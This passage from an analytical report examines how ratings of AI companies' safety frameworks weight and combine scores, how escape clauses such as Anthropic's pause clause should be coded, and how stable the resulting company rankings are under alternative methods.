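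Principal components analysis finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between companies. It looks objective because nobody states a preference, but it gives little weight to an item that doesn't vary with the others. If almost every framework let its author amend it at will, scores for amendment clauses would hardly vary and would get very little weight, even though free amendment might be the greatest weakness in all the frameworks. A dozen frameworks are also too few to estimate correlations well.

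Whichever method a team uses, it should settle the weights before seeing the scores. Prabhakar and colleagues' scheme for scoring national AI policies allows custom weights only if the evaluator declares them in advance, justifies them and also reports the result with the default equal weights. A panel that awards an overall grade without stating any weights can't follow this rule.

### Equal weights are still weights

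Giving every item one point is still a choice of weights, because a topic divided into more items counts for more in the total. The White House study gave equal weight to its 30 indicators, but it could have given equal weight to the eight commitments instead, or to the three themes under which the White House grouped them (safety, security and trust).

| Commitment | Indicators | Weight if indicators are equal (as published) | Weight if commitments are equal | Weight if themes are equal |
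|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (safety) | 3 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Information sharing (safety) | 4 | 13.3% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Security of model weights (security) | 3 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Third-party reporting (security) | 2 | 6.7% | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| Watermarking (trust) | 4 | 13.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Public reporting (trust) | 7 | 23.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Research on societal risks (trust) | 4 | 13.3% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
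| Society's greatest challenges (trust) | 3 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

In the published scores, public reporting counts three and a half times as much as third-party reporting (rewarding outsiders who find faults in a company's systems). If the themes had equal weights, third-party reporting would count twice as much as public reporting. All three schemes are "equal" in some sense, and the study contains no argument that publishing information matters more than hearing from outsiders.

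One argument for the published weights is that a commitment with seven parts requires more of a company than one with two. But the number of parts depends partly on how the commitment was divided into indicators. For example, reporting where a model is suitable and reporting where it is unsuitable are separate indicators, but a different team might have merged them.

Prabhakar and colleagues give each of their five categories 20% of the total, which avoids this imbalance between categories but not between criteria. One category has six criteria and another has four, so each criterion is worth 3.3% of the total in the first and 5% in the second. A scheme can weight both categories and criteria equally only if every category has the same number of criteria.

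### Stated and effective weights

A dimension's influence on a ranking also depends on how much its scores vary. SaferAI's governance scores run from 7% to 49% and have a weight of a quarter, so they can separate two companies' totals by up to 10.5 points. Risk analysis has the same stated weight, but its scores run only from 5% to 28%, so they can separate totals by less than 6 points.

Paruolo and colleagues illustrate this with a dean who gives equal weight to professors' publications, teaching and administrative work. If the scores are unrelated and publications have seven times the variance of the other two, publications account for 78% of the variance in the totals and the others for 11% each. (The paper prints 1.6% for the others, but its own formula gives 11%.) A professor who publishes a lot will therefore rank high almost regardless of teaching.

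The effective weight of a dimension is its share of the variance in the totals:

effective weight = covariance(wx, S) / variance(S),

where *wx* is the dimension's weighted score and *S* the total. Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. The effective weights add up to 100%, but one of them can be negative if a dimension tends to be low where the total is high. Paruolo and colleagues therefore prefer a measure that they call the main effect, which is the average reduction in the variance of the totals if a dimension were held fixed. When the relationship is a straight line, this equals the squared correlation between the dimension and the total.

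Stelling and colleagues published neither measure, so the figures below are calculated from their rounded dimension scores for the twelve companies. The last column assumes linear relationships.

| Dimension | Range of scores | Stated weight | Effective weight | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7–32% | 25% | 20% | 67% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5–28% | 25% | 17% | 60% |
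| Risk treatment | 5–41% | 25% | 31% | 79% |
| Risk governance | 7–49% | 25% | 32% | 70% |

Governance has almost twice the effective weight of risk analysis. The main effects add up to far more than 100% because companies that do well on one dimension tend to do well on others. Governance has the largest effective weight and risk treatment has the largest main effect, but risk analysis is lowest on both measures.

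How much companies' scores vary on a dimension matters for ranking the companies, but the dimension's stated weight is what matters for judging how good a single framework is. If every company scored 5% on risk analysis, the dimension would have no effect on the ranking, but it would still lower every total.

SaferAI could make the effective weights nearly equal by dividing each dimension's scores by their standard deviation. But this would make a point on risk analysis worth about 1.7 points on governance only because companies differ less on risk analysis. It would also magnify small differences on the dimension where the whole industry is weakest, and the ratio would change whenever SaferAI added a new company to the rating.

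Making all four main effects equal would be even stranger, because it would require weights of about 1% for risk identification, 58% for risk analysis, 10% for treatment and 31% for governance. In most of the indices that Paruolo and colleagues examined, matching influence to stated importance would have required negative weights. Publishing the effective weights next to the stated weights is better than tuning the stated weights.

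### Counting the same thing twice

Risk identification needs such a small weight in that calculation because it largely duplicates risk analysis. The two dimensions have a correlation of 0.91 across the twelve companies. If they measure the same quality, their stated weights give that quality a combined weight of 50%.

A high correlation doesn't prove double counting, however. In an example from the OECD handbook, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88. These indicators might be duplicates or might measure separate aspects of technology adoption, and the only way to tell is to consider what each one means. In SaferAI's case, a company could identify a threat without setting a threshold for it, or the reverse, so these are different tasks. The two scores probably correlate because companies that work on one task also work on the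 other, so dropping a dimension would be a mistake.

Overlap is a clearer fault when the indicators are defined so that one fact earns points twice. In the White House study, a company passes one indicator if it belongs to a forum that shares information and another if that forum shares information on risks. Joining one suitable forum can therefore satisfy two of the 30 indicators, as many as there are for the whole commitment on third-party reporting.

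A score for bindingness is especially prone to double counting, because a phrase such as "where appropriate" is both vague and an exit option. If coders mark a clause down for both, one phrase lowers the score on two dimensions. Prabhakar and colleagues merged items that needed the same evidence and split items that combined features which can differ in practice. By that test, specificity and exit options should stay separate, because a clause can have both an exact trigger and a waiver. But the codebook should assign phrases such as "where appropriate" to one dimension.

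### Publishing a profile instead

A team can avoid choosing weights by publishing the score for each dimension without a total. This preserves differences that an average hides. SaferAI gives both xAI and NVIDIA 16% overall, but xAI scores higher than NVIDIA for risk identification (22% vs. 14%) and risk analysis (21% vs. 11%) but lower for risk treatment (5% vs. 14%) and governance (16% vs. 23%). A reader who cares mainly about safeguards would want to know about xAI's 5% for risk treatment.

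Reporting the four dimensions separately gives readers 48 numbers for twelve companies instead of a simple answer. In 33 of the 66 pairs of companies, one scores at least as high as the other on all four dimensions, so no set of positive weights could reverse their order. In the other 33, readers have to decide which dimensions matter more to them. Many will simply average the four numbers, which weights the dimensions equally without any argument for doing so. Companies can also advertise their best dimension and leave out the rest.

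Simple totals have practical value too. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* cites research by Kogen on the 2018 edition of an index that scores technology companies on users' rights. Kogen drew on internal documents and interviews with companies and civil society groups, and found that the index gave social movements clear and newsworthy information. A profile with no total might have received less attention.

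Evaluators can publish both a total and category scores, as SaferAI does, but the order matters. Prabhakar and colleagues advise readers to start with the category results and the evidence, and to treat small differences in the total as meaningless until evaluators have tested their agreement and tried other weights. For bindingness, the category scores could be just three numbers, for specificity, conditionality and exit options. Most readers can take in three numbers, and they could then tell a framework that scores 90, 50 and 10 from one that scores 50 on all three, though both average 50.

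## Whether one escape clause should cancel the rest

A reader who sees separate scores for specificity, conditionality and exit options still has to decide what a very low score on exit options does to the other two. One view is that it wipes them out. An exact deadline for a pause is worth nothing if the company can ignore it whenever it likes, so a score that gives credit for the deadline is misleading. In steps, the argument is:

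1. A commitment binds its author only if the author can't leave it at will.
2. An unrestricted exit option lets the author leave at will.
3. Therefore a commitment with an unrestricted exit option doesn't bind its author, however specific it is.

Step 1 nearly follows from the definition of bindingness, because a company can't break a commitment that it may leave at will. However, a commitment that doesn't bind the company as a whole can still bind people within it. "We will stop training within 24 hours of a failed test, unless the chief executive decides otherwise" leaves the company free to continue, but it forbids a research team from doing so without the chief executive's approval.

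Step 2 is true by definition if "unrestricted" means that leaving requires no reason, no notice and nobody else's consent. Few real exit options are like that. An exit option may also cover only some of a framework's commitments. A clause that lets a company end a pause doesn't release it from a promise to publish test results, so the clause should cancel the credit for the pause but not affect the rest of the framework's score.

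The conclusion covers only unrestricted exits, so it can't be used to score a narrow one. The argument also applies to provisions other than exits. A clause too vague to break doesn't bind anyone, and a promise that depends on a condition that can never be met doesn't either.

The political scientist Gary Goertz argues in *Social Science Concepts* (2006) that the way a measure combines scores should match the structure of the concept. If every feature is necessary, a strong feature can't make up for a missing one, and he recommends rules such as taking the lowest score. If a concept requires only enough features from a list, adding the scores is reasonable. Bindingness seems to have elements of both structures. A text that fails completely on any of the three features isn't binding, but a moderately specific text that is moderately hard to escape becomes more binding if either feature improves.

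### Rules that limit compensation

Suppose coders score two texts from 0 to 1 on specificity, unconditionality and resistance to exit. Text A gets 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and text B gets 0.6 on all three. The table compares the two kinds of mean with four rules that apply the voiding argument more or less strictly.

| Rule | Procedure | Text A | Text B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | Average the three scores | 0.60 | 0.60 |
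| Geometric mean | Take the cube root of their product | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Minimum | Take the lowest score | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Multiplicative gate | Multiply the average of the other two by the exit score | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| Veto threshold | Average the three, but give zero if any is below 0.2 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Lexicographic order | Rank by exit score and use the others only to break ties | Second | First |

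All four rules rank text B above text A, but they differ in which improvements raise a score. Under the minimum, text A would gain nothing from perfect specificity and lose nothing if its specificity fell to 0.2. The multiplicative gate gives some credit for the other features, but it sharply lowers text B's score for exits that are only moderately easy to use. Under the veto threshold, raising text A's exit score from 0.19 to 0.20 would make its total jump from 0 to 0.63. Lexicographic order is the most extreme, since a text with 0.61 on resistance to exit and almost nothing on the other two features would rank above text B.

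Economists also use "non-compensatory" for methods that treat weights as votes, which can give the opposite result. *Noncompensatory/nonlinear composite indicators for ranking countries* (Munda and Nardo, 2009) proposes one such method. With equal weights, it would rank text A first, because A scores higher than text B on two of the three features. Text B would rank first only if resistance to exit had more than half of the total weight. The method ignores how far apart the scores are, so a very low score on one feature can't cancel the others.

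The multiplicative gate fits the voiding argument best, provided that it applies to each commitment separately and coders give a zero only to unrestricted exits. It is less clear whether coders could recognise one.

### Anthropic's pause clause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) covered what would happen if the company had a model that needed the stronger protections of the ASL-3 Security Standard but couldn't provide them yet. If another model in training proved at least as capable as that model, Anthropic promised, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard". The clause has an actor, an action, a trigger and an end point.

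The escape clause about competitors with weaker safeguards appeared two pages later, in a footnote to the rules on amending the policy. It said Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". If it did, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk from AI, including from its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a different pause clause. It applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. A highly capable model is one that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under this clause, Anthropic will delay development and deployment as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". In a separate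 clause, Anthropic promises a delay if all competitors with such models have strong safety measures that it has yet to match. Neither clause requires a delay if a competitor has such a model and weak safeguards.

A coder could treat the words about a lead as a condition. Competitors' progress is largely outside Anthropic's control, and outsiders can see some of it in the models that competitors release.

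But the test is what Anthropic believes about its lead. The policy doesn't define "significant", and it says the company will often lack the information to know which scenario applies and will have to use its best judgement. That makes the clause look like an exit option, though not quite an unrestricted one, because Anthropic can't simply choose what to believe. A company that told investors it had a long lead while resuming training on the grounds that it had none would be contradicting itself in public.

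The clause could also be a different commitment. Under the old policy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. The new clause makes the duty to delay depend on Anthropic's position relative to them. Coders will record a weakening if they compare the two as versions of one promise, but a removal and an addition if they treat them as separate promises.

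The best solution is probably to code the parts of the clause separately, which makes the clause weak but not void. Whether a lead exists belongs under conditionality, and Anthropic's power to judge that belongs under exit options. The clause doesn't cover the case of a reckless competitor, which is a gap in what Anthropic promised rather than a condition or an exit option.

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the more careful ones could no longer do safety research. It acknowledges that this had not yet happened. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

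Critics reply that people had relied on the old promise. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now regard any AI developer's safety commitments as worthless. A commenter in the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argues that the old text read as unconditional, and that if Anthropic had always meant its commitment to depend on other companies, it could have written that. The footnote in version 2.2 weakens this argument, since it made the safeguards depend partly on competitors. But it treated a reckless competitor as an exceptional case in which Anthropic might lower its standards, and it imposed duties on Anthropic if it did so. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has no duty to delay in that case.

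If every developer promises to pause only when the others do, all of them can keep their promises without anyone pausing. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across companies.

The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to reverse the change, and its reviewers complained that companies' retreat from pause pledges had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk. Even so, its panel gave Anthropic's safety framework a B-, the highest of the nine companies. Whatever rules the individual reviewers used, the weaker pause clause did not cancel the rest of the framework in the panel's average.

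The clause may soon matter. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told the US financial regulator in a November 10, 2026 filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026) uses the same threshold to define a "highly capable" model. If Anthropic is about to build such a model, its duty to delay depends on whether it has clear evidence that no competitor is close. Outsiders would struggle to judge this because they can't see all the forecasts behind the company's determination.

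Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, and had recently paused the general release of new frontier models. CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* quotes him as saying that no incident had prompted the delay in training and that the company had acted "proactively". A company with a weak clause can evidently still pause. But a voluntary delay isn't evidence that the text is binding, because the company could also choose to end the delay. In version 3.4, Anthropic states that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases that its commitments don't cover. The delay is consistent with that sentence, but continuing to train after seriously considering a pause would have been consistent with it too.

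### Objections to a strict gate

Some escape clauses are harder to use than others. Under version 3.0, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company, must both approve the published risk report if a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' systems already pose similar risks. That rule would probably apply if Anthropic ended a delay because a competitor had caught up. A chief executive who needs two other bodies to agree and has to publish a justification is less free than one who can decide alone. A yes-or-no gate either treats both as equally free or treats the more restricted one as having no escape clause.

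Companies can also amend almost every policy they write. If the power to amend counts as an unrestricted exit, every framework scores zero and the score can't distinguish between them. Counting only discretion over pausing wouldn't help much, because Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies they studied use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for steps like pausing.

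The usual reply is that amending a promise is different from waiving it. Until a company changes its text, acting against the promise still breaks it, and the change itself is public. This is a good reason not to score every framework zero, but the protection depends on how hard the text is to amend. Anthropic needs its board's approval and must publish a change log, yet it issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Version 2.2 required it to publish a new text before the changes took effect. Version 3.0 allows it to publish on the day they take effect, so a company could in principle announce that it is dropping a promise and act against it the same day.

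One objection is that a narrow escape clause may make a firm promise possible. A company that fears an unconditional pause could ruin it may refuse to promise one, or promise one and then withdraw the promise under pressure. An escape clause limited to emergencies could let it commit firmly to pausing in all other cases. A rule that lets any escape clause cancel the rest would then give the lowest score to the kind of commitment least likely to be withdrawn.

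Anthropic's history gives mixed support to the idea that an escape clause helps a commitment last. Its worry about competitors shows why a company might want an exit, and Semafor reported that a board member wrote of not wanting to tie the company "to the mast". But version 2.2 already contained an exit, with duties attached, in case competitors were reckless, and Anthropic still replaced the promise nine months later. The limited exit didn't preserve the firm commitment, although a promise with no exit might have been replaced sooner.

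### Error in a single item

A gate also makes the score depend heavily on one coding decision. Suppose a text has no unrestricted exit, its other features average 0.8, and coders misread the exit item one time in ten. With a yes-or-no gate, the text scores 0.8 when they read the item correctly and 0 when they don't. The standard deviation of the score is

0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.24.

If the same item instead carries a third of a sum, a misreading costs a third of a point, and the standard deviation is

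⅓ × √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.10.

If each of twelve frameworks without unrestricted exits has an independent 10% chance of wrongly scoring zero, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. Adding more criteria wouldn't reduce this risk. Random errors partly cancel in an average of 65 criteria, but a mistaken zero overrides the scores on all 65 if the gate applies to the whole framework.

An error rate of one in ten may be optimistic for exit clauses. Coders often agree least on rare features, and an exit clause may appear far from the promise it weakens. Someone who coded the pause clause in version 2.2 and stopped at the end of its section would have missed the footnote.

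Using three coders and taking the majority view would reduce the error rate to 2.8% and the standard deviation to 0.13 if the coders' errors were independent. The errors wouldn't be independent if the codebook had no instruction to read the footnotes. Adding coders also can't settle whether a clause like the one in version 3.0 is an exit or a condition, because that depends on the codebook's definition of an exit.

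### Grading exits

A compromise is to keep the multiplication but grade exits by how much they restrict the author, then multiply the average of the other features by that grade. The values below are only illustrative.

| How the author can leave the commitment | Grade |
|---|---|
| At any time, without a reason or notice | 0 |
| By judging for itself that a stated condition holds | 0.25 |
| As above, but it must publish the decision and its reasons | 0.50 |
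| As above, and a body independent of management must approve | 0.75 |
| Only by amending the policy, with public notice in advance | 1 |

With five grades, an unrestricted exit still cancels the commitment, as the voiding argument requires, but an ordinary power to amend the policy doesn't if the company has to give notice. Coding errors also change the score less. If the other features average 0.8 and coders mistake a grade of 1 for 0.75 one time in ten, the score's standard deviation is 0.06, compared with 0.24 if they make errors equally often with two grades. Five grades are harder to apply than two, but even if coders made that mistake one time in three, the standard deviation would be only 0.09.

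Coders would still disagree about Anthropic's clause. Its wording about what the company believes suggests 0.25, but the approval rule for risk reports could justify 0.75 if it applies. If the other features averaged 0.4, the commitment would score 0.10 with the first value and 0.30 with the second. The codebook would have to specify whether an approval rule elsewhere in the policy counts.

A grade of zero needs the strongest safeguards against error because it is the only grade that cancels everything else. A team could require two coders to find an unrestricted exit independently and quote the words that create it. If each coder wrongly sees such an exit 10% of the time, requiring both to see it reduces the chance of a false zero to 1%. But if each also misses a real exit 10% of the time, the chance of missing it rises to 19%, so a third person should check every case in which only one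 coder found an exit.

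## How stable the rankings are

A ranking depends on many choices, including which documents to score, how to grade an escape clause, how far apart to space the levels, what weights to use and how to combine the dimensions. Most of these choices have more than one defensible option. The less the ranking changes when researchers try the other options, the more stable it is.

To test rank stability, statisticians first use uncertainty analysis, in which they simultaneously vary all the choices made in building the index and record how far the ranks move. They then use sensitivity analysis to work out which choices caused the movement. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005) proposed in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* that teams use both while they build an index. They had country rankings in mind, but the method works equally well for companies.

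An uncertainty analysis has five steps:

1. List every choice that could reasonably have gone another way.
2. Write down the alternatives for each choice and how likely each one is to be right.
3. Pick one alternative for each choice at random, then score and rank the companies.
4. Repeat this thousands of times.
5. Report how often each company finished in each place.

A single number can summarise the movement. The average shift in rank is

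R = (1/n) × Σ |reference rank − new rank|,

where *n* is the number of companies and the reference is usually the published ranking. If two neighbours out of twelve swap places and nobody else moves, R is 2/12, or 0.17.

### SaferAI's twelve companies re-ranked

The simplest version of this test uses only the four dimension scores that Stelling and colleagues published for each company. The last two columns of the table replace SaferAI's plain average of those scores with their geometric mean and their minimum. These recalculations, and all others below that use SaferAI's scores, are this report's own.

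| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance | Published total | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 | 21 | 41 | 49 | 34 | 32.4 | 21 |
| OpenAI | 32 | 28 | 38 | 35 | 33 | 33.0 | 28 |
| G42 | 17 | 18 | 24 | 38 | 24 | 23.0 | 17 |
| Meta | 23 | 27 | 20 | 15 | 21 | 20.8 | 15 |
| Google DeepMind | 22 | 21 | 27 | 11 | 20 | 19.2 | 11 |
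| Microsoft | 7 | 13 | 28 | 24 | 18 | 15.7 | 7 |
| Amazon | 11 | 16 | 23 | 22 | 18 | 17.3 | 11 |
| xAI | 22 | 21 | 5 | 16 | 16 | 13.9 | 5 |
| NVIDIA | 14 | 11 | 14 | 23 | 16 | 14.9 | 11 |
| Magic | 12 | 14 | 8 | 10 | 11 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Naver | 7 | 7 | 8 | 17 | 10 | 9.0 | 7 |
| Cohere | 7 | 5 | 12 | 7 | 8 | 7.4 | 5 |

The next table gives the ranks. Each of the last four columns leaves out one dimension and averages the other three, to show how much a company's rank depends on the omitted dimension. An equals sign marks a tie.

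| Company | Published | Geometric mean | Minimum | Without identification | Without analysis | Without treatment | Without governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| G42 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Meta | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3= |
| Google DeepMind | 5 | 5 | 5= | 7 | 4 | 6 | 3= |
| Microsoft | 6= | 7 | 9= | 4 | 5 | 9 | 7= |
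| Amazon | 6= | 6 | 5= | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| xAI | 8= | 9 | 11= | 9 | 9 | 5 | 7= |
| NVIDIA | 8= | 8 | 5= | 8 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Magic | 10 | 10 | 8 | 10= | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Naver | 11 | 11 | 9= | 10= | 10 | 11 | 12 |
| Cohere | 12 | 12 | 11= | 12 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Average shift in rank | – | 0.3 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Anthropic and OpenAI take the first two places in every column, but their order reverses in three of the seven. Anthropic leads because of its governance score, which is 14 points higher than OpenAI's. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, with the rest split equally, OpenAI would rank first.

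xAI's place is the least stable. It ties for eighth in the published ranking, but its 5% for risk treatment puts it joint last under the minimum, and it rises to fifth if risk treatment doesn't count. Microsoft moves between fourth and ninth because it scores well on treatment and governance and badly on risk identification. Amazon, which has the same total as Microsoft, never leaves the places from fifth to seventh because its four scores are much closer together. Cohere is always last or next to last.

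SaferAI rounds its scores to whole percentages, so any average of them can be off by up to half a point, and a gap of less than one point may not be real. This affects several places in the table. Without risk identification, for example, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google DeepMind finish fourth to seventh within two points of one another. Rounding could be just enough to erase OpenAI's lead under the geometric mean, but not its seven-point lead under the minimum or Anthropic's published lead over OpenAI. It also means the true threshold for the governance weight could be anywhere from 13% to 25%.

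### Every possible set of weights

The re-ranking changes one choice at a time. A full uncertainty analysis of the weights alone can be done by hand, because a formula gives the share of all possible sets of four weights under which one company scores higher than another. The table shows this share for five pairs of companies, first with every set of weights equally likely and then with only the sets that give each dimension at least 10%.

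The last column covers coding error. The weights stay equal, the published lead is treated as the true one, and coders are again assumed to be off by one 25-point level on a third of the 65 criteria.

| Pair | Published lead (points) | Lead holds, any weights | Lead holds, each weight at least 10% | Lead holds if coded again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic over OpenAI | 1.0 | 57% | 63% | 65% |
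| OpenAI over G42 | 9.0 | 99% | 100% | Over 99% |
| G42 over Meta | 3.0 | 66% | 80% | 88% |
| Meta over Google DeepMind | 1.0 | 70% | 78% | 65% |
| NVIDIA over Magic | 4.5 | 96% | 100% | 96% |

Anthropic ranks first only slightly more than half the time when the weights vary. But Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places, in either order, with 97% of all possible sets of weights, and with every set that gives each dimension at least 10%. With the same 10% minimum, Magic, Naver and Cohere fill the bottom three places more than 99.9% of the time.

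G42's lead over Meta is three times as large as Meta's lead over Google DeepMind, but the two leads hold about equally often when the weights change. The size of a lead is therefore a poor guide to its stability. G42 scores 23 points higher than Meta on governance but lower on both risk identification and risk analysis, so their order depends heavily on the weight given to governance.

### Which choice matters most

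Sensitivity analysis divides the variation in a result among the choices that produced it. The usual measure is the first-order index,

Sᵢ = V(E(Y | Xᵢ)) / V(Y),

where *Y* is the result, *Xᵢ* is one of the choices, *E* is an average and *V* is a variance. To calculate it, a researcher fixes one choice at each of its alternatives in turn, averages the result over all the other choices, and asks how much those averages vary compared with the result itself.

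Suppose the team wants to measure Anthropic's lead over OpenAI in points and has only two choices to make. It can use the arithmetic mean or the minimum, and it can weight governance at 10% or 40%.

| | Governance at 10% | Governance at 40% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | −1.6 | +3.6 | +1.0 |
| Minimum | −7.0 | −7.0 | −7.0 |
| Average | −4.3 | −1.7 | −3.0 |

The four results have a variance of 19.4. The averages for the two rules (+1.0 and −7.0) have a variance of 16, so the rule accounts for 83% of the total. The averages for the two weights have a variance of 1.7, or 9%. The remaining 9% or so is an interaction, because the effect of the governance weight depends on the rule: it changes the result under the arithmetic mean but not under the minimum. The total-effect index, which adds a choice's interactions to its first-order index, is 91% for the rule and 17% for the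 weight.

These shares depend on which alternatives the team considers. If it compares the arithmetic mean with the geometric mean rather than with the minimum, the weight accounts for about 90% of the variation and the rule for 9%. A team could make almost any choice look harmless by testing it only against a close alternative, so it should publish the alternatives with the results and preferably choose them before it sees any ranking.

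### When different groups rate the same companies

Comparison with other groups' ratings is a tougher test of stability, because those groups made all their choices independently. SaferAI puts Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, Zach Stein-Perlman's scorecard, had Google DeepMind 15 points ahead. The Future of Life Institute's panel has also ranked Google DeepMind above Meta.

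Stelling and colleagues attribute the difference to scope, since theirs is the only one of the three ratings limited to frameworks. They add that Meta's framework has more explicit commitments on risk modelling (working out how a danger could turn into harm) and more detailed ones on monitoring after release, while Google DeepMind's relies more on discretionary wording. They consider the ratings complementary because they measure different things.

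SaferAI's scores partly support this account. Meta has the highest risk modelling score of the twelve companies, 41%. Google DeepMind covers known risks much better, which lowers Meta's overall score by 2.5 points relative to Google DeepMind's, but Meta's lead in risk modelling offsets roughly all of that. Monitoring is a weaker explanation. It is part of risk treatment, where Google DeepMind leads by 27% to 20%, so Meta's disadvantages on the other treatment criteria outweigh any advantage it has in monitoring. Most of Meta's overall lead comes from risk analysis and governance.

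AI Lab Watch's categories show that scope explains at least some of the disagreement. In a July 2025 copy of the scorecard, Stein-Perlman (2025) gave Google DeepMind 26% and Meta 0% for planning, which covers preparing for the possibility that dangerous capabilities arrive soon. For sharing information about risks, the scores were 13% and 0%. A company can do either of these things without mentioning it in a framework. The scorecard's totals also deserve some caution. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information, though he thought the numbers were much better than nothing.

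One of the six domains graded by the Future of Life Institute covers only safety frameworks, which allows a more direct test. If scope explains the whole disagreement, Google DeepMind's advantage should disappear in that domain. The table compares the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) with the winter edition that followed.

| | Google DeepMind, summer 2025 | Meta, summer 2025 | Google DeepMind, winter 2025 | Meta, winter 2025 |
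|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score (out of 4.3) | 1.76 | 1.06 | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Safety frameworks | D+ | D+ | C+ | D+ |

In the summer, the two companies tied on frameworks, as expected under the scope explanation. In the winter, Google DeepMind was a full grade ahead, a gap as large as the one between the overall scores. The higher grade may reflect a newer version of its framework. But SaferAI scored version 3.0 of that framework and found some of its wording weaker than before, so the two groups may have judged similar material differently.

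No set of domain weights could have put Meta ahead of Google DeepMind in the panel's ranking, because the panel graded Google DeepMind at least as high as Meta in all six domains in both editions.

SaferAI's ranking and the winter ranking agree reasonably well on the five companies that both groups rated. They put eight of the ten pairs of companies in the same order, so Kendall's tau (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders) is 0.6. They disagree on the order of Meta and Google DeepMind and of Meta and xAI. Both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second.

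### Scope, measurement and weights

Investors face the same problem with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance record. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of 924 companies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.55, below the minimum Krippendorff set for even tentative conclusions. Credit ratings from different agencies correlate at 0.99, partly because creditworthiness is clearly defined.

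Berg and colleagues separated three causes of disagreement. Scope divergence arises when agencies consider different attributes, for instance when only one looks at lobbying. Measurement divergence arises when they assess the same attribute with different indicators, as when one agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of court cases. Weight divergence arises when they give the same attributes different importance.

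To calculate how much of the disagreement came from each cause, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 common categories, such as water or child labour, and averaged each agency's indicators within a category. They then used regression to estimate how each agency turned category scores into its final rating. These estimates reproduced the ratings with 79% to 99% accuracy.

| Source | Share of ESG disagreement | Possible example in AI safety ratings |
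|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | SaferAI's checklists and the Future of Life Institute's panel judge the same framework differently |
| Scope | 38% | AI Lab Watch scores planning that a framework may not mention |
| Weights | 6% | SaferAI gives governance a quarter of the total and another group gives it less |

If AI safety ratings followed the same pattern, agreeing on weights would reduce disagreement only a little, and agreeing on which documents to read would still leave most of it. The groups would have to agree on what counts as evidence for each attribute. The Meta and Google DeepMind case loosely fits this pattern, with signs of scope and measurement divergence but little sign that weights matter.

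The percentages may not apply to AI safety ratings. They describe differences between agencies' ratings of hundreds of companies, whereas changing the weights within SaferAI's rating can reverse its top two companies. Nobody has published the same decomposition for AI safety ratings, and it would be hard to produce. The Future of Life Institute's panellists grade whole domains, so there are no indicator scores to sort into common categories. The groups have also rated too few of the same companies for a regression.

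Berg and colleagues also found a rater effect, often called a halo effect. A company that does well in one category tends to do well in the same agency's other categories, and this explained 15% of the variation in category scores after allowing for the company and the category. SaferAI's scores could contain a similar effect, because one researcher did the first scoring for three dimensions and a colleague did it for governance. The first researcher's three dimensions have an average correlation of 0.67 with one another and 0.53 with governance. A halo effect would produce a difference in this direction, but with twelve companies it could easily be chance. Risk treatment, one of the three, doesn't fit the pattern, because it correlates more strongly with governance (0.74) than with either of the other two.

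### The AI Pluralism Index

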